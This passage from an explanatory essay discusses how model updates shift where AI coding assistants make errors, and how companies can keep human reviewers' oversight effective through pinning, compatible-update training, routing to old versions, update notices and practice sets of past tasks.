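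The main drawback of pinning is that the company gives up newer versions' improvements. With the old version, the reviewer misses 45 of the 65 errors in 1,000 patches. Suppose a new version makes the cue worthless, so the reviewer picks 100 patches at random and catches a tenth of the errors. If the new version makes fewer than 50 errors per 1,000 patches, this reviewer misses fewer than 45. Cutting errors by about a quarter is therefore enough to make up for losing the cue.

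Even if all the new version's errors were in patches that the reviewer skims, the company would be better off updating if there were fewer than 45 of them. Some updates improve by far more than this, as Claude Opus did in Cuadron and Gupta's tests. Pinning makes most sense when new versions are only slightly better, or when a company needs time to test a large change before adopting it.

Going back to an old version after a bad update can cause problems too, because reverting is itself an update. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 would break about three times as many judgments as the original upgrade did. Providers also eventually retire every pinned version. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces people who value a particular model to switch. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using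 a model after its shutdown date, but it doesn't promise this.

### Training the new version to avoid new errors

A *compatible update* introduces no errors where the old version was right. Bansal and colleagues define it formally. Let *h₁*(*x*) be the old version's output on input *x*, let *h₂*(*x*) be the new version's, and let *A*(*x*, *u*) mean that *u* is an appropriate output for *x*. The update is globally compatible if, for every *x*,

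*A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))*

The arrow means "implies". For a locally compatible update, the condition covers only inputs on which a particular user trusts the system, written *m*(*x*):

*[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))*

A reviewer needs local compatibility, but a developer with millions of users can't track what each one trusts. A globally compatible update is locally compatible for everyone, so Bansal and colleagues aim for global compatibility and settle for as few new errors as possible.

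Ordinary training ignores the old version. It adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term that applies only where the old version was right:

*new loss = L + λ × D, where D = L if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong*

The constant λ sets how much extra weight training gives to errors on cases the old version got right. If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, then *L* = −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2. With λ = 2, the loss stays at 1.2 if the old version was wrong on this case but rises to 3.6 if it was right. Training therefore gives more weight to preserving the old version's correct answers than to fixing its errors.

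To test whether updates need an extra training term that favours keeping the old model's correct answers, researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was always better overall, but with ordinary training it kept only 40% to 76% of the first model's correct answers. Adding the term raised that share. Small increases reduced accuracy only slightly, but larger ones made the new model noticeably worse.

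Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either everywhere or only where the old one was right. Both methods did worse than the added term because the old model's probabilities were a poor guide. Backward Compatibility ML, an open-source library linked to this research, lets developers use such loss functions and compare two model versions in simple diagrams.

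These models were far smaller than a language model. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, tried a related idea on language models that a company has adapted to one task. The company does this by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and must train a new one whenever the underlying model changes. MUSCLE then trains the new adapter further. When the model with this adapter predicts the next token correctly, training moves its predictions closer to those of the new model before this extra training. When it gets the token wrong, training moves them closer to the old model's.

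The table shows some of the results. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Echterhoff and colleagues report negative flips as a share of all cases, which the table converts to a share of the old version's correct answers.

| Update | Test | Accuracy: old, new, new with MUSCLE | Negative flip rate without MUSCLE | Negative flip rate with MUSCLE |
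|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 73%, 73%, 80% | 14.1% | 8.4% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | HellaSwag | 72%, 72%, 78% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 70%, 78%, 78% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 24%, 33%, 37% | 35% | 31% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 30%, 48%, 51% | 20% | 14% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 3%, 30%, 27% | 59% | 58% |

MUSCLE's best result is a 41% reduction in negative flips, for Llama on HellaSwag. But MUSCLE also made that model more accurate, and a model with fewer errors has fewer negative flips even if its errors are on different questions than before. Yan and colleagues' ratio adjusts for this by dividing the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. MUSCLE lowered this ratio from 52% to 41%, so roughly half of the improvement came from making fewer errors, and the rest came from making more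 of them on questions the old version also got wrong.

MUSCLE was least effective at preventing flips when one version was much better than the other. With Phi 1 and 1.5 on mathematics, it prevented almost none and lowered accuracy by three points, which is unsurprising because the old model solved only 3% of the problems. With MUSCLE, the share of conversation summaries that got worse fell by 16% to 27%.

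Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that when a new version can't correct the old one's mistakes, it should repeat them, because users may have learned to cope with them. This makes sense for reviewers, since a familiar wrong answer is easier to spot than a new one. An update that replaces a familiar error with a new one therefore does harm that the negative flip rate doesn't count. MUSCLE made such changes less common for Llama and Vicuna on HellaSwag, but had little effect on the Phi models.

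Later methods aim to reduce negative flips in other settings. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses flips that occur when developers train a model on human preferences, which can make it refuse questions it used to answer. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses flips in image classifiers. Its method is designed to keep the margin between an answer and its alternatives wide, on the premise that an answer flips easily when the model only narrowly preferred it.

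Most companies that use commercial models can't apply any of this themselves. MUSCLE requires both versions' probabilities for every token, and it doesn't cover updates that change a model's vocabulary. Customers are also losing the ability to adapt some models. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's remaining self-service customers won't be able to start new training jobs. Compatibility therefore depends mostly on the companies that make the models. Even a perfectly compatible update can make a cue worthless, as when the new version fixed most time-zone errors and changed nothing else.

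### Sending risky cases back to the old version

A company that still has both versions could use the new one for most work and the old one where a new error seems likely. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. They ranked risk by either the new model's confidence or the difference between the two versions' probabilities.

| Update | Test | New errors caught using confidence | New errors caught by comparing versions | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
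|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40% | 27% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs (MBPP) | 15% | 31% | 0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Short programs (HumanEval) | 0% | 29% | +1.8 points |

Picking cases at random would have caught about 10%. Both rankings usually caught more, but every case sent back risks losing an answer that the new version would have got right. These losses cancelled out the benefit in two of the three tests, and the gain in the third was about three of 164 programs. Sheng and Lu also chose which comparison to use after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

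Another drawback of this arrangement is that some patches come from the old version and some from the new one, so the reviewer has to learn two error boundaries and may not know which applies. It might help if the system marked the patches from the old version, because the reviewer could then use the old cues on them.

### Telling reviewers what changed

Companies can also explain an update rather than change it. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for experts' inability to say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two patients a month apart and get different diagnoses. Ordinary explanations of an AI's output don't help much here, since they describe only how the current version works.

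One objection is that people are opaque in this way too. Colleagues change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that such changes also cause trouble, as when repeated changes to guidance on protective equipment confused hospital staff early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and one colleague affects far fewer decisions than a widely used AI system.

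Hatherley considers explanations that compare how a model's old and new versions reason about similar cases, but these would only approximate what changed and might make people overconfident. A simpler option is an *update card*, a short notice listing changes in a system's accuracy, limitations and error boundary. Hatherley doubts that update cards would solve the problem, because they describe a model in general and don't explain why a particular output changed.

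Someone checking patches needs to know that the new version mishandles currencies, but not why. A card showing that currency errors had risen from 5% to 35% would be enough to redirect their attention on the first day. But whoever writes the card has to know about the increase. Bansal and colleagues point out that an update can change a model's errors in arbitrary ways, and that it is often impossible to summarise the changes in terms people understand. They also doubt that experts can spare the time to be retrained after every update.

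Too much information can also be a problem. If a scaffold has several releases a week and each comes with a notice, reviewers will soon stop reading the notices, including the one about currency code. Hatherley warns that update cards could overload people who already have difficult decisions to make, and that writing them would be impractical for a system that changes every other day.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose telling users only about changes above a threshold. The provider chooses several measurements of the system, such as its accuracy for different groups of patients, and records them when the system goes into use (*m₀*) and after each update (*mᵢ*). It informs users if

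*Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε*

where Δ measures how different the two sets of measurements are and ε is the threshold. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

Ferrario and Hatherley give the invented example of a system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After the hospitals upgrade their scanners, the provider retrains the system. It becomes slightly more accurate overall, but recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. They would put a one-line warning about patients over 75 on the screen where doctors see the recommendation, with a short comparison one click away and a full record for auditors. Doctors would also confirm that they had received the warning, so that a later investigation could establish who knew what.

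Whether this works depends largely on what the provider measures. In the update that moved errors to currency code, the overall error rate stayed at 6.5%. If the provider measures only that rate, Δ is zero and reviewers aren't told about the change. If it also measures time-zone and currency patches separately, the changes of 15 and 30 percentage points add up to 45, which should exceed any sensible threshold. The provider therefore has to suspect that currency code matters before it can report the change.

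The rule also compares every update with the original system, which stops a provider from making a large change in many small steps without telling anyone. But suppose one update moves errors from time zones to currencies and the next moves them back. The third version closely resembles the first, so the rule triggers no warning, even though reviewers have just learned the second version's errors. Comparing each version with the last one that reviewers were told about would avoid this. Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing how such notices affect people's decisions to later research.

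The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap. It requires a new assessment of *high-risk* systems, whose purpose affects people's safety or rights, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Turning the stroke adviser into a system that decides by itself would count, as would an unplanned update that reduced its accuracy enough to affect compliance.

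In Ferrario and Hatherley's example, the retraining after the scanner upgrade would not count, because the system still meets its requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance are also exempt. The rule determines whether a system may stay on the market, and a system can remain legal even if it starts making errors where its users don't expect them. The patch-writing system probably wouldn't be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

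### Practising on the new version

A company can keep a fixed set of past tasks, run each new version on them and show reviewers what it now gets wrong, without waiting for the provider to describe the update. OpenAI similarly advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. But if the company runs each model only once, it can't tell the effects of the update from chance.

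Suppose the company keeps 200 tasks for which it has reliable tests: 50 that involve time zones, 50 that involve currencies and 100 others. A random selection would contain only about 20 of each special kind, which is too few to show much. The company then takes these steps:

1. It runs the old version twice on every task, in the scaffold and with the prompt that reviewers actually deal with. Each run passes 182 tasks, but the two disagree on 8. Both runs pass 178 tasks and both fail 14.
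2. It runs the new version twice in the same way.
3. It picks out the tasks that the old version passed twice and the new version failed twice.

Running everything twice matters because some tasks pass or fail almost at random. If 16 of the 200 tasks have an even chance of passing and the rest always give the same result, two identical runs will disagree on 8 tasks on average, as they do here. Comparing one old run with one new run would then show about four "new failures" even if the update had changed nothing. Counting only tasks that passed both old runs and failed both new ones cuts this to about one.

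Here is what the company might find after the update that moved errors to currency code.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Failures per run, old version | Failures per run, new version | Passed twice before, failed twice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time zones | 50 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Currencies | 50 | 3 | 18 | 13 |
| Other | 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 18 | 23 | 15 |

About one of the 15 new failures is due to chance, and 13 involve currencies. The company learns this before the reviewer sees any patches from the new version, instead of 36 working days later. Telling reviewers that time-zone failures have fallen is also useful, because they can then stop some needless checks.

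The totals are misleading, however. The new version had 23 failures and the old one 18, but they are equally accurate in everyday work, because currency tasks make up a quarter of the set and only a tenth of real patches. The set is useful for finding where errors have moved, but to estimate the overall error rate, the company has to weight each kind of task by how often it occurs in real work.

Reviewers could then practise on the 15 new failures, mixed with 15 patches that the new version got right, including some currency patches. They would judge each patch and then immediately be told whether it was correct. At 15 patches a day, this would take two days. About two-thirds of the new version's currency patches are fine, and a reviewer who saw only failures might start to reject every currency patch. The company should also tell reviewers the real error rates, since half of the practice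 patches are wrong.

### Evidence that teaching works

There is some evidence that people can learn an AI's weak spots from well-chosen examples. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had online workers answer questions with an AI's help. The workers first went through a small set of examples, which an algorithm had picked to represent where the AI could and couldn't be trusted, and wrote down their own guidelines. Those who drew the right lessons did better afterwards, but seeing good examples wasn't enough for everyone.

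In a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues therefore gave people the lessons directly. An algorithm found groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. Teaching people these descriptions could make the human-AI team more accurate. In the patch example, a reviewer would see the 13 currency failures along with the rule "check currency conversions".

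Solomon and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since people chose better between an old and a new agent when they saw a situation that showed how the two differed. But none of these studies followed professional reviewers through an update to a language model, so we can only guess how much two days of practice would help them.

### Limits of a practice set

The tests have to be automatic. Two runs of the new version on 200 tasks produce 400 patches, and a reviewer grading 15 a day would need 27 working days, more than half the life of a version that is replaced after nine weeks. The company can reuse the old version's results from the previous update, so it needs to grade those only once. It should save them, because some providers redirect requests for a retired model to another model, and the company may not be able to run the old version later.

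A company still needs reviewers even if automatic tests can find the errors in the practice set. The set consists of past tasks, and for many of them someone wrote the test only after a fault had been found. Practising on these tasks helps reviewers check new work that has no such test yet, such as a patch that converts currencies in a slightly different way.

Rerunning a set of 200 past tasks is less useful for finding rare or unfamiliar errors. If a fault affects one task in 200, a random set of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The set also can't cover kinds of work that the company has only just started giving to AI. For someone who reviews a single long run each day, collecting 200 past runs takes most of a year, and rerunning them could be expensive.

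A company's practice set is meant to outlast many versions of a model, so it is safer to keep it independent of any one provider. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another product, Promptfoo.

### When to stop relying on intuition

Without a practice set, a reviewer can still find out about an update by reading everything closely for a while. Close reading reveals most errors at once, and the 12 currency patches needed to confirm the new cue arrive within eight working days, so the reviewer learns the cue much sooner than by waiting for bug reports. But the reviewer has to read 120 patches closely in that time instead of 12.

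Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. Suppose a close check takes ten minutes and always finds the error if there is one. It pays for itself when

*chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking*

For an ordinary patch with a 5% chance of being wrong, the check is worth making if a missed error would create more than 200 minutes of work. For a time-zone patch, with a 20% chance, the threshold is 50 minutes. The cue therefore affects whether to check only when a missed error would create between 50 and 200 minutes of work, since below that range neither kind of patch is worth checking and above it both are.

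A fault that could lose customers' money or expose their data will normally do far more harm than losing 200 minutes. The reviewer should check all patches that could contain such a fault, before and after any update, and use intuition only to decide where in a patch to look first. If there isn't time to check them all, the company needs more reviewers or fewer patches, because a better feel for the latest version won't make up for the lack of time.

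For less serious errors, intuition is worth using once the reviewer has had time to adjust to the update. It is least reliable in the first weeks after an update, when the model and scaffold have changed together, or when the next version will arrive before the reviewer can learn this one. If an agent produces one long piece of work a day, the reviewer never sees enough cases to learn from, and has to rely on tests and on comparing the work with the original request.

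Reviewers can also turn what they know into tests. Someone who has learned that time-zone patches often fail at the spring clock change can write a test that runs each patch across that change. The test takes some effort to write, but it applies the same check whichever model version wrote the patch, so reviewers don't have to relearn how to spot that error after the next update.
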